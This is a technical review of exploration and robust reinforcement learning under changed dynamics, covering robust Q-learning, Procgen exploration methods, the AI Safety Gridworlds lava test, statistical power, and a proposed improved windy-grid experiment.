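The other reason is that FrozenLake gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so a hole has value 0 and no state has a lower value. If the table starts at zero, min V is always zero and the robust rule is exactly ordinary Q-learning with a lower discount factor, for example 0.81 instead of 0.9 at ρ = 0.1. A lower discount factor also passes on less of the noise in the value estimates of later states, which might explain the better results. Running ordinary Q-learning with the discount factor γ(1−ρ)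 would show whether it does, because the two agents should then be identical.

A test on the Taxi task fits the theory better. In this test, the environment sends the agent to the worst state in its table with probability p, and robust Q-learning outperforms a method that trains the agent against a learning adversary.

Other FrozenLake results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) compares robust and ordinary Q-learning on an 8×8 version with perturbations of 0.01 and 0.1. The robust agents do worse once their uncertainty set is large enough to include values that cannot be transition probabilities. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) perturbs the test environment, as the wind test does, and reports that the robust algorithm beats its ordinary version in most cases.

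### How a robust learner explores

A robust learner still has to explore, because it learns its values from experience. In Wang and Zou's method, a fixed behaviour policy collects the data and the robust update learns from it. In their experiments, this policy chooses among all moves at random. The number of steps they need has the same form as the bound for ordinary Q-learning, with the share of visits to the least-visited state-action pair, μ_min, in the denominator, so neglecting some pairs slows a robust learner just as much. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this approach, combining a contamination set with an exploratory policy such as ε-greedy.

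Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, instead make the agent explore through its robust values. Their agent counts the transitions it has seen, estimates the training dynamics from the counts, and computes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + worst-case value of the next state + bonus(s,a)

where the bonus shrinks as the count for (s,a) grows. Unlike the UCB bonus on the windy grid, this one is part of the value, so the backups carry it to neighbouring cells and the agent can set course for an unexplored corner far away.

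Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, criticise both approaches. A separate behaviour policy ignores robustness while it collects data, and a count bonus is largest early in training, when it can outweigh the robust value estimate. In both cases the agent may act recklessly when it knows least. This matters less in a simulator, where a fall during training does no harm and only the frozen policy counts, than in a hospital or a warehouse, where mistakes during training have real consequences.

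One method uses the same quantity to control both caution and exploration. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the effects of each move and values the move by a quantile of that distribution. Suppose an untried move leads either to a state worth 1 (a success) or to a state worth 0, and the agent considers every probability of success equally likely. The move is worth 0.2 at the 0.2 quantile and 0.9 at the 0.9 quantile. After nine successes and no failures, these values rise to 0.85 and 0.99. A low quantile therefore makes the agent avoid unfamiliar moves and a high one makes it favor them, but the difference shrinks with experience.

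The agent sets the quantile level u for each pair at its k-th policy update:

u = max( 1 − δ × n × ln(2k)/√k , u_min )

where n is the pair's visit count divided by the average count, δ sets the strength of the caution, and u_min is the lowest level allowed. With δ = 1, a pair with an average number of visits starts near the bottom, reaches 0.47 by the hundredth update and 0.90 by the ten-thousandth. A pair with a tenth of the average visits is already at 0.95 by the hundredth.

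Song and colleagues prove that regret, the agent's total shortfall during learning, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of steps T, when averaged over the environments initially considered possible. Four times as much training therefore halves the bound on the average loss per step. This holds whether regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment or against the best cautious policy. In the first case, caution weakens the bound by adding a term proportional to δ. To keep that term from dominating, they suggest δ = 1/√(SA) for S states and A actions. On a 4×4 grid with four moves this is 1/8, and the level for an average pair then never falls below 0.87. This setting makes the agent optimistic from the start, so a designer who wants early caution has to accept a weaker bound.

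The tests cover two kinds of environment, with 100 runs each. One is RiverSwim, a chain of 6 or 10 states with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end, which the agent reaches by moving against a current. The adaptive agent had lower regret than posterior sampling, a standard method that draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Agents with a fixed quantile level of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 all stayed near the start of the longer chain.

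The second environment is a FrozenLake with a shortcut that leads into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9. Holes don't end the episode, but the agent needs five moves on average to get out. The adaptive agent again had lower regret than posterior sampling, and so did the agents with fixed levels. Among these, a level of 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3, because too much caution can keep an agent from learning that a route is safe.

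These tests don't include an agent with count bonuses, so they don't test the criticism of such bonuses. The environment also stays the same throughout. Song and colleagues protect the agent from its own ignorance of one fixed environment, and measuring how the frozen policy would perform in wind would require a separate test.

### States that training never reaches

All these methods learn from the states they visit, so they can't learn about a state that the training dynamics rule out. Lu and colleagues show that this can make any learning algorithm fail. Their example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives 0. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. Under the uncertainty set, the adversary can move it to the bad state with probability ρ. One of the two actions there returns it to the good state with probability p, and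 the other with a lower probability q, but the agent can't know which is which because it never visited the bad state in training.

Two such worlds, with the helpful action swapped, look identical in training, so any agent must choose badly in at least one of them, however it explores. With episodes of three steps, the wrong choice lowers the worst-case return by ρ(p − q). For ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, that is 0.07 out of a possible 2.79. This loss is small, but more training never shrinks it, and in longer versions of the example it grows with the length of the episode.

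Making the bad state barely reachable doesn't help. Lu and colleagues consider a good state that leads to the bad one with probability 2^(−H), where H is the number of steps in an episode. At 20 steps, that is about one move in a million. They also report that Dong and colleagues' 2022 claim of square-root regret for this problem relies on a misused lemma. Song and colleagues still cite that bound for comparison.

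The robust Q-learning rule has the same gap. If the agent has never been in the pit beside route A, the pit's value is still its initial zero. Then min V can't reflect the danger, even though the designer has allowed for falls.

Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that rewards are never negative and that the worst state has a robust value of zero. A hole that ends the episode with no further reward satisfies this assumption. The adversary can then do nothing worse than send the agent into the hole, where it has nothing to learn. Under this assumption, they prove that guarding against the original set is equivalent to multiplying later values by 1−ρ and guarding only against dynamics that raise each training probability by a factor of at most 1/(1−ρ). These dynamics keep zero probabilities at zero, so the calculation excludes unseen states.

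Under this assumption, their agent finds a policy within ε of the best worst-case return after a number of episodes that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

min(H, 1/ρ) × H² S A / ε²

With 20-step episodes and ρ = 0.1, robust Q-learning needs half as many samples as ordinary Q-learning. A stronger adversary makes the distant future matter less, so the agent has less to learn.

The agent still learns nothing about the unseen states from this assumption. If the wind pushes it into an unfamiliar side cell instead of a hole, it may wander there until time runs out. Its return would then meet the guarantee, which already allowed for a hole, but an agent that knew the way would have reached the goal. The guarantee therefore limits the worst case but doesn't remove the coverage loss described earlier.

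*ORVIT* (2025) does not need the assumption because it measures the size of the set with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) or χ² divergence. Both are infinite for any change that makes an impossible transition possible, so the set never includes such changes. This removes the difficulty, but on many grids it also removes the protection. If every move succeeds in training, a KL set of any size contains only the training dynamics, so the robust agent is the same as an ordinary one.

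This difficulty has a more practical solution in a simulator. Lu and colleagues point out that it disappears if the learner can sample any state and action. On a small grid, the experimenter can allow this by starting some training episodes in cells the agent couldn't otherwise reach.

### The cost of guarding against a whole set

Rectangular sets are convenient to compute with, but they often include dynamics that could not occur. In the grid, the same wind blows over every cell, but a rectangular set lets the adversary choose a different wind for each cell and move. Suppose a pit lies beside either route A or route B, but not both, and makes the first step of that route fail with probability 0.4. An agent that takes A 49% of the time and B otherwise averages a return of about 1.34 wherever the pit is. A rectangular set allows both pits at once, which lowers the best return a policy can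 guarantee to 0.776.

The designer must also choose the size of the set in advance. When only the first step of A can fail, a fairly wide range of sizes works, because even a small ρ makes the agent take B, and B gives up little reward if nothing goes wrong. Other problems may have no safe option that gives up so little. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* uses cross-validation to pick the size, which is sensible if the validation worlds resemble the test world but otherwise leaves the designer guessing.

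### Telling the agent the dynamics

If the designer can measure the test dynamics before the agent acts, the agent can learn values for many dynamics in training and use the ones that match the test. It then doesn't need to train against the worst case. In the two-route example, it would take B if the pit is there and A otherwise.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, train a neural network to do this. They assume that the dynamics are a weighted mixture of known patterns, such as "the move succeeds" and "the agent slips to the left", and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The value of an action is then

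Q(s,a) = pᵀ τ(s,a) w

where p contains the weights of the dynamics, w those of the reward, and τ is a matrix that the network learns. The matrix also depends on which policy the agent would follow and on the dynamics for which that policy was made. At test time the network stays frozen, and only p and w change.

The test uses a 3×4 grid with one blocked cell, an exit worth 1 and an exit worth −1. The agent moves as intended with a given probability and otherwise slips to one side. It trains with success probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 and two step penalties, and is then tested on 620 combinations of probability and penalty. Over five runs, it chooses the best move in 93.6% of states on average. A comparison method trained the same way, but without the dynamics as an input, does so in 86.7%. If the score covers the nine cells where the agent has a choice, the agent gets about half a cell wrong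 on average, and the comparison method slightly more than one.

One ablation shows that large value errors don't always mean a poor policy. A version trained with two success probabilities but a single step penalty had the largest value errors but the second-best policy accuracy, at 91.3%. Its errors often left the ranking of the moves unchanged.

The task is easier than the wind test because the agent receives the true weights at test time and every success probability it meets lies between the two it trained on. A probability of 0.8, for instance, is an equal mixture of the two training worlds. The paper's theorem covers mismatched dynamics, but its bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, a difference of one percentage point in the success probability can already make the bound larger than the greatest possible loss.

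Nikulski and colleagues also train with ε-greedy exploration and acknowledge that it may explore poorly. If an agent never learned the values for a cell, knowing the test dynamics exactly doesn't help it there.

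## How far results from small grids carry

UCB beat ε-greedy on two small grids where the agents kept a separate table entry for every cell and move. A neural network that plays from screen images can't count visits this way, because it rarely receives the same image twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a version of uncertainty-driven exploration for networks and tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with levels generated by a program. The agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then plays levels it has never seen.

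A new Procgen level puts walls, enemies and backgrounds in new places, but each key still does what it did before. The agent meets new states while the transition dynamics stay the same, so Procgen is closer to the moved start on the 5×5 grid than to the wind test.

### Exploring where value estimates disagree

The method is called EDE, for Exploration via Distributional Ensemble. It builds on QR-DQN, a form of deep Q-learning that predicts a distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average, and represents this distribution by 200 quantiles. EDE attaches five such predictors, or heads, to one shared network and trains each on different samples of the agent's experience. Let θ_ij be the j-th quantile that head i predicts, θ̄_j its average over the M heads, and Q the average of everything. EDE then computes two variances:

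σ²_epi = (1/NM) Σ_j Σ_i (θ_ij − θ̄_j)²

σ²_ale = (1/N) Σ_j (θ̄_j − Q)²

where N is the number of quantiles. The first measures how much the heads disagree. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce. The second measures how widely the returns themselves vary. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the agent collects.

Suppose an agent has two heads that each predict two quantiles of the return. In one state, both heads predict 0 and 10, because the same screen occurs in an easy level and in a hard one. The epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 25. In another state, one head predicts 3 for both quantiles and the other predicts 7 for both, so the epistemic variance is 4 and the aleatoric variance is 0. If the agent explores by total variance, it prefers the first state, although it has nothing left to learn there.

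EDE takes the action with the highest Q + wσ_epi. To keep the data varied, 64 copies of the agent play at once, each with its own weight w, from about 18 down to about 0.5.

In these 2023 results, with five runs per game, EDE had almost three times the median score of QR-DQN and more than twice its interquartile mean. But when Jiang and colleagues gave plain DQN a bonus based on ensemble disagreement, it scored lower than DQN with ε-greedy. They attribute this to the bonus mixing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because in a second comparison QR-DQN did much worse with a bonus for total uncertainty than with one for epistemic uncertainty alone. Exploring by uncertainty therefore kept its advantage with neural networks only when the uncertainty was estimated carefully. The windy grid could not have revealed this problem, because its UCB rule uses visit counts, which randomness in the returns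 does not distort.

The average also hides large differences between games. The table gives final scores on the training levels and on new levels, with PPO for comparison.

| Game | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 27.5 | 22.1 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Dodgeball | 15.9 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Heist | 7.2 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
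| Chaser | 2.2 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Miner | 1.1 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 8.4 |

Jiang and colleagues group the last four games as tasks that need long-horizon planning, which value-based methods still handle badly. The training scores suggest at least two different problems. On Miner and Chaser, EDE hardly learned the training levels, so its test score is weak evidence about generalization. On Heist, EDE learned the training levels as well as PPO did, but more exploration in training did not prevent it from losing most of its score on new levels.

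The Procgen results support the claim that exploration helps, but they can't show that coverage is the reason. On the 5×5 grid, every method reached a perfect training return, so any difference at test had to come from what the agents had learned about other cells. On Procgen, even the best training scores are far from the optimum, and for many games the algorithms that score higher in training also score higher at test. EDE may do well on new BigFish levels because it explored states that matter only on those levels, or because it got better at BigFish overall. It also benefited from BigFish being the only game used for tuning.

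The same goes for Crafter, a survival game with unlimited generated worlds and no separate test set. EDE scored 11.7% there, against 4.3% for Rainbow. According to the main text, only the exploration changed, but the appendix also lists a different way of representing the return distribution, larger batches and the removal of prioritized replay. EDE takes about 2.5 times as long per step as QR-DQN, which comparisons at equal numbers of game steps don't take into account.

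### Exploring at test time

Another use of exploration worked best in Maze and Heist, two of the games where EDE failed. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained one agent purely to explore and let it take over at test time whenever the agents trained for reward were uncertain.

Zisselman and colleagues started from the observation that exploration carried over to new levels better than reward-seeking. They trained one agent to maximise state entropy within each episode, with a memory of the episode so far, and another to maximise the game's reward. Both trained on 200 levels. On new Maze levels, the exploring agent's score fell by 1.7% and the reward-seeking agent's by 38.8%. The drops were 8.5% and 27.5% on Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% on Miner. Because a small drop alone proves little, they also compared the exploring agent's training score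 with those of hand-written strategies, such as following the left-hand wall, and found them close.

They suggest that a reward-seeking agent can memorise the solution to each training level, while exploring the whole level is harder to memorise. In an extreme test, they hid the walls and the goal of Maze from an agent with memory. It still solved 85% of 128 training mazes, presumably by bumping into walls until it recognised the maze, but did no better than chance in new ones.

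The resulting method, ExpGen, trains an ensemble of reward-seeking agents alongside the explorer. If the ensemble agrees on an action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, the explorer chooses the action, which may bring the agent to a place where the ensemble agrees again. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 74% of new Heist levels and 83% of new Maze levels, compared with 66% on Maze for the previous best method.

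In the mazes with blocked cells, a state-entropy bonus computed from one episode at a time was a weakness, because it favours one long winding route over several short ones. In ExpGen, that preference helps because the agent has to search an unfamiliar level. The parameters stay frozen, so the test is still zero-shot. An agent of this kind might also cope better in the bottom row of the windy grid, where greedy Q-learners get stuck. UCB helped in a different way, by improving the Q-table before the test, whereas ExpGen compensates for gaps in what the reward-seeking agents learned.

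*Explore-Go*, by Weltevrede and colleagues, uses exploration during training to vary where learning begins. In each episode, the agent first explores for some time and then learns the task from wherever it ends up. To prepare for a windy grid, the agent could use this method to practise directly in cells off its usual route, as long as it can reach them without wind.

### When the agent goes on learning

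*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024) tests how quickly agents recover when they keep training after their world changes, which is a different ability from the one the wind test measures. It compares eleven exploration methods, all built on the same learning algorithm, PPO. In one gridworld the keys swap doors, in others lava becomes harmless or deadly, and a simulated walker's thighs grow from 15 to 30 cm. The main measure is how many steps the agents need after the change to get back to 95% of their best performance.

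The methods that did well most consistently either add randomness to the agent or reward varied experience. NoisyNets, for example, adds randomness by putting trainable noise into the network's weights. In the gridworlds, methods that learned the first task slowly tended to adapt faster to the second. This could be partly because an agent that never fully learned the first task has less to unlearn, so the comparison leaves out runs that didn't converge before the change.

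These results don't show how a frozen policy would perform. If harmless lava becomes deadly, a policy that has learned to walk through it will keep doing so, whichever exploration method it was trained with. An agent recovers from this shift loss only by learning again, and its speed of recovery depends on how it explores after the change, whereas a frozen policy doesn't explore at all.

*Is Exploration All You Need?* is still useful for judging how far gridworld results carry, because its findings changed when it moved from grids to a walker. Rewarding varied experience mattered less for the walker, and methods that ignore time did best. The paper suggests that this is because any two different moves on a grid are equally unlike each other, while a walker's good actions are mostly small variations of one another. That explanation is a guess, since the comparison rests on a single change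 to the walker's body, but the reversal is a reason not to rank exploration methods on grids alone.

### The lava grid and its two agents

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes one of the best-known small tests of changed environments. An agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. It trains on one layout and is tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. It observes the whole grid as a matrix of numbers, including the new position of the lava.

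Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each: Rainbow, which learns values and explores with ε-greedy, and A2C, a policy gradient method with an entropy bonus. In the changed world, Rainbow's average score was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others pushed against the same wall until the episode ended.

These averages don't show how often each failure occurred. Suppose a successful crossing returns about 40, a fall into the lava about −55, and an episode that runs out of time −100. Rainbow's average of −72.5 could then mean that it crossed safely in 20% of episodes and ran out of time in the rest, or equally that it never crossed, fell in 61% and ran out of time in 39%. A designer would respond differently to these two results. Leike and colleagues also trained each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce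 the variance, which is an awkward choice for a test of robustness.

With a single training layout, at least three explanations fit the failures. The agent may never have learned what to do beside the lava (coverage loss). It may have learned a route along the edge of the bridge that the shift made deadly (shift loss). Or the network may have responded badly to an unfamiliar picture. The lava never moved in training, so the agent had no experience linking the lava's position in the picture to the right move. When that position changes at test, the new input values can push the network's output in an arbitrary direction, even in cells familiar from training.

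The 6-point difference between the agents isn't evidence about exploration either, because Rainbow and A2C also differ in their update rule, their use of old experience and their networks' outputs. Leike and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They ran the agents as baselines, and they deliberately avoided training on many layouts because the test would then have required little generalization. They write that an agent could succeed either by watching the lava and reacting to it or by keeping as far from it as possible in training. The second approach resembles Sarsa's detour on the cliff. Testing on more layouts could distinguish the two, because an agent that only keeps its distance fails once the bridge moves far enough.

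### Sampled actions and the encoding of position

Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, looked more closely at agents that get stuck. The grid is 7×7 including the outer wall, which leaves a 5×5 room. The agent trains on 1 to 16 combinations of start and goal and is then tested on ten others, whose goals are in cells that never held a goal in training. The actions have the same effects in training and testing, so the experiment tests generalization to new goals rather than new dynamics. The agents use a very simple network, essentially one matrix of weights applied to a picture of the grid. Each result is an average over 20 repetitions, and an episode lasts at most 100 moves.

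| Training games | Q-learning, highest value | REINFORCE, sampled | REINFORCE, agent-centred picture | the same, with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 28% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 | 7% | 24% | 93% | 100% |
| 4 | 9% | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 2 | 5% | 20% | 62% | 91% |
| 1 | 7% | 18% | 35% | 89% |

The percentages are the shares of test games in which the agent reached the goal. The Q-learning agent, which took the highest-valued action, almost always ended in a loop, such as moving up from one cell and back down from the next. REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, samples its actions, so it can leave such a loop. It also learns by a different update, so comparing the second and third columns of the table doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. Charniak reports cleaner evidence in a footnote. When he let the Q-learner sample its actions according to their values, it did far better on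 new goals. He dropped this version from the study because it also behaved in odd ways he couldn't explain.

These results lack a baseline for random movement. An agent that moves at random in a 5×5 room needs about 56 moves on average to find a goal, so it would succeed within 100 moves in roughly 80% of games. Sampled REINFORCE did much worse, succeeding in 18% to 28%. It had been trained to head for the old goals, and the little randomness it kept was seldom enough to get it away from them. Sampling helps an agent that has learned the wrong behaviour, but in a room this small, an untrained agent moving at random would do better. The agent-centred version with four or more training games is the first to beat random movement, and when it succeeds it takes only two to five moves more than necessary.

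That improvement came from the encoding alone. In the ordinary picture, each cell of the room has a fixed place, and the agent moves around. A wall to the agent's left therefore involves different weights in different rows, and the network has to learn about each case separately. Charniak redrew the picture with the agent always at the centre. A wall on the left then always appears in the same position, so what the network learns about it in one row applies in every row. Building in the room's rotations and mirror images extends this to walls on all sides.

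For the windy grid, this suggests that exploration matters most when the agent uses a table. Such an agent can learn about a cell only by visiting it, and UCB makes it visit them all. An agent that sees a picture centred on itself, with the goal shown, could learn on its usual route to move towards the goal, and then do the same in a corner it had never seen. Much of the coverage loss might then disappear without any change in exploration. The same point also makes the failures on the lava grid harder to interpret, since both agents there saw the grid in fixed coordinates.

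Exploration had a modest effect in these tests. With symmetry built in and one training game, adding an entropy bonus raised the success rate from 89% to 94%, but also raised the number of wasted moves in successful games from 1.5 to 3.4.

### Many runs and many worlds

A small test can also mislead because it includes too few changed environments. TAPE, Pan's cellular automaton benchmark, changes only the transition rule between training and test, which makes it one of the cleanest tests of changed dynamics. In its first version, dated January 2026 and labelled work in progress, the best method at test was PEARL-DQN, which infers the current rule from recent experience. Its success rate on held-out rules was 0.307, but the 95% interval ran from 0.019 to 0.595.

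The interval is this wide because there are only five held-out rules and the success rate varies greatly between them. It is probably still too narrow, because the calculation uses the factor 1.96, which is right for large samples. With five values, the usual t-distribution gives 2.78, and the interval then runs from 0 to about 0.71. Pan warns against fine distinctions on this evidence but also offers an explanation of why inferring the rule works best. It may well work best, but the data don't yet establish that. SGN-MPC, in second place, had a success rate of 0.203. If the true rates and their spread were as measured, an experimenter would need about 110 held-out rules per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the top two methods. Testing both on the same rules might reduce that number, because some rules are probably hard for every method.

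Pan recommends at least 10 to 15 independent training runs, or seeds, and 20 to 30 where results vary a lot. More seeds alone would not narrow this interval much. Suppose the experimenter tests in W changed worlds with S separately trained agents in each. The standard error of the average is then

√( σ_w²/W + σ_s²/(WS) )

where σ_w is the standard deviation between worlds and σ_s the standard deviation between agents in the same world. If these are 0.3 and 0.2, then 100 agents in each of five worlds give a standard error of 0.134. Ten agents in each of 50 worlds give 0.043, with the same 500 tests. Even with infinitely many agents, five worlds could not bring the error below 0.134.

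The 100 runs behind each setting in the wind experiment therefore show reliably which agents do better in the one wind tested, but they give no information about a sideways or weaker wind, because no agent was run in either. Since the policy is frozen, the experimenter can easily find out by testing the same trained agent in as many changed environments as desired.

### What small grids do well

These weaknesses have more to do with how researchers have used small grids than with the grids themselves. On a grid with 49 cells, the experimenter can calculate the best policy for any test dynamics and separate shift loss from coverage loss exactly, which nobody can do for BigFish. If better exploration helps a tabular agent, the reason can't be that it gave a network better features, because there is no network. Repeating a grid experiment also takes very little compute. The grid experiments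 of Jiang and colleagues cover dozens of settings with 100 runs each, while their network experiments took about 250 days of GPU time for comparisons with five runs.

Leike and colleagues also argue for simple tests because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a grid is unlikely to be safe in a complicated world. They add that a test suite can show that a problem exists but never that it doesn't. A failure on a grid is thus stronger evidence than a success, but Charniak's results show that even a failure can be misleading. The same learning rule went from 28% to 90% when only the picture changed, so the 28% depended on the picture as well as the rule. Before concluding that an exploration method fails, an experimenter should check that it still fails with a different encoding.

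### A better test

A stronger version of the wind experiment could still run on an ordinary computer. It could use 40 different 7×7 layouts, some open, some with inner walls and some with holes. In each layout, the agents would train without disturbances for the same number of steps. The experimenter would then freeze them and apply four kinds of change.

| Change at test | Sizes | Expected effect on an agent that knows only its route |
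|---|---|---|
| the move fails and the agent stays put | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | delay only |
| a random move replaces the chosen one | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | often ends up one or two cells off the route |
| a gust blows the agent one cell in a fixed direction | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | drifts to one side of the grid |
| a gust blows the agent two cells in a fixed direction | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | lands in cells far from the route |

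The first row is a control. An agent that stays put never leaves its route, so exploration should make no difference. If UCB still performed better, the cause would have to be something other than knowledge of distant cells.

A comparison of exploration methods should use the same update rule for all of them. For ε-greedy, UCB and purely random movement, that rule should be one-step Q-learning with a step size of 1. The weights tried for UCB should include small ones such as 0.1. Policy gradients should have a separate comparison between agents with and without an entropy bonus.

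Training return doesn't help in choosing ε and c when almost every setting finds the shortest route. To choose them without test data, the experimenter could set aside 20 of the layouts and pick the values that give the highest share of cells where the policy's move is optimal in the undisturbed grid. This requires the exact solution, which is available, but no knowledge of the wind. The other 20 layouts, with 16 changes each, make 320 test worlds.

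The experimenter calculates the best policy and the shift loss for every test world before looking at any trained agent, using one rule to break ties. The experimenter then calculates the exact return of each frozen policy in each test world. With three exploration methods and 100 runs per layout, this comes to 96,000 small calculations. Cells that the agent can reach only with the wind's help need a separate count. Testing each policy twice, once with its highest-rated action and once with a small amount of randomness, would also help show how much of the loss comes from loops.

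The 320 worlds are not independent, because each layout appears in 16 of them. To get a valid confidence interval for UCB's lead, the experimenter should resample whole layouts first and then the runs within them. If rarely visited cells explain the lead, it should be zero when moves merely fail, grow as gusts carry the agent further from its route, and shrink as all agents train for longer.

The last step is to replace the table with a small network and repeat the experiments, once with the grid shown in fixed coordinates and once with it centred on the agent. If UCB does best in the first case but not in the second, its extra visits were compensating for the network's inability to generalise from one cell to another in fixed coordinates.
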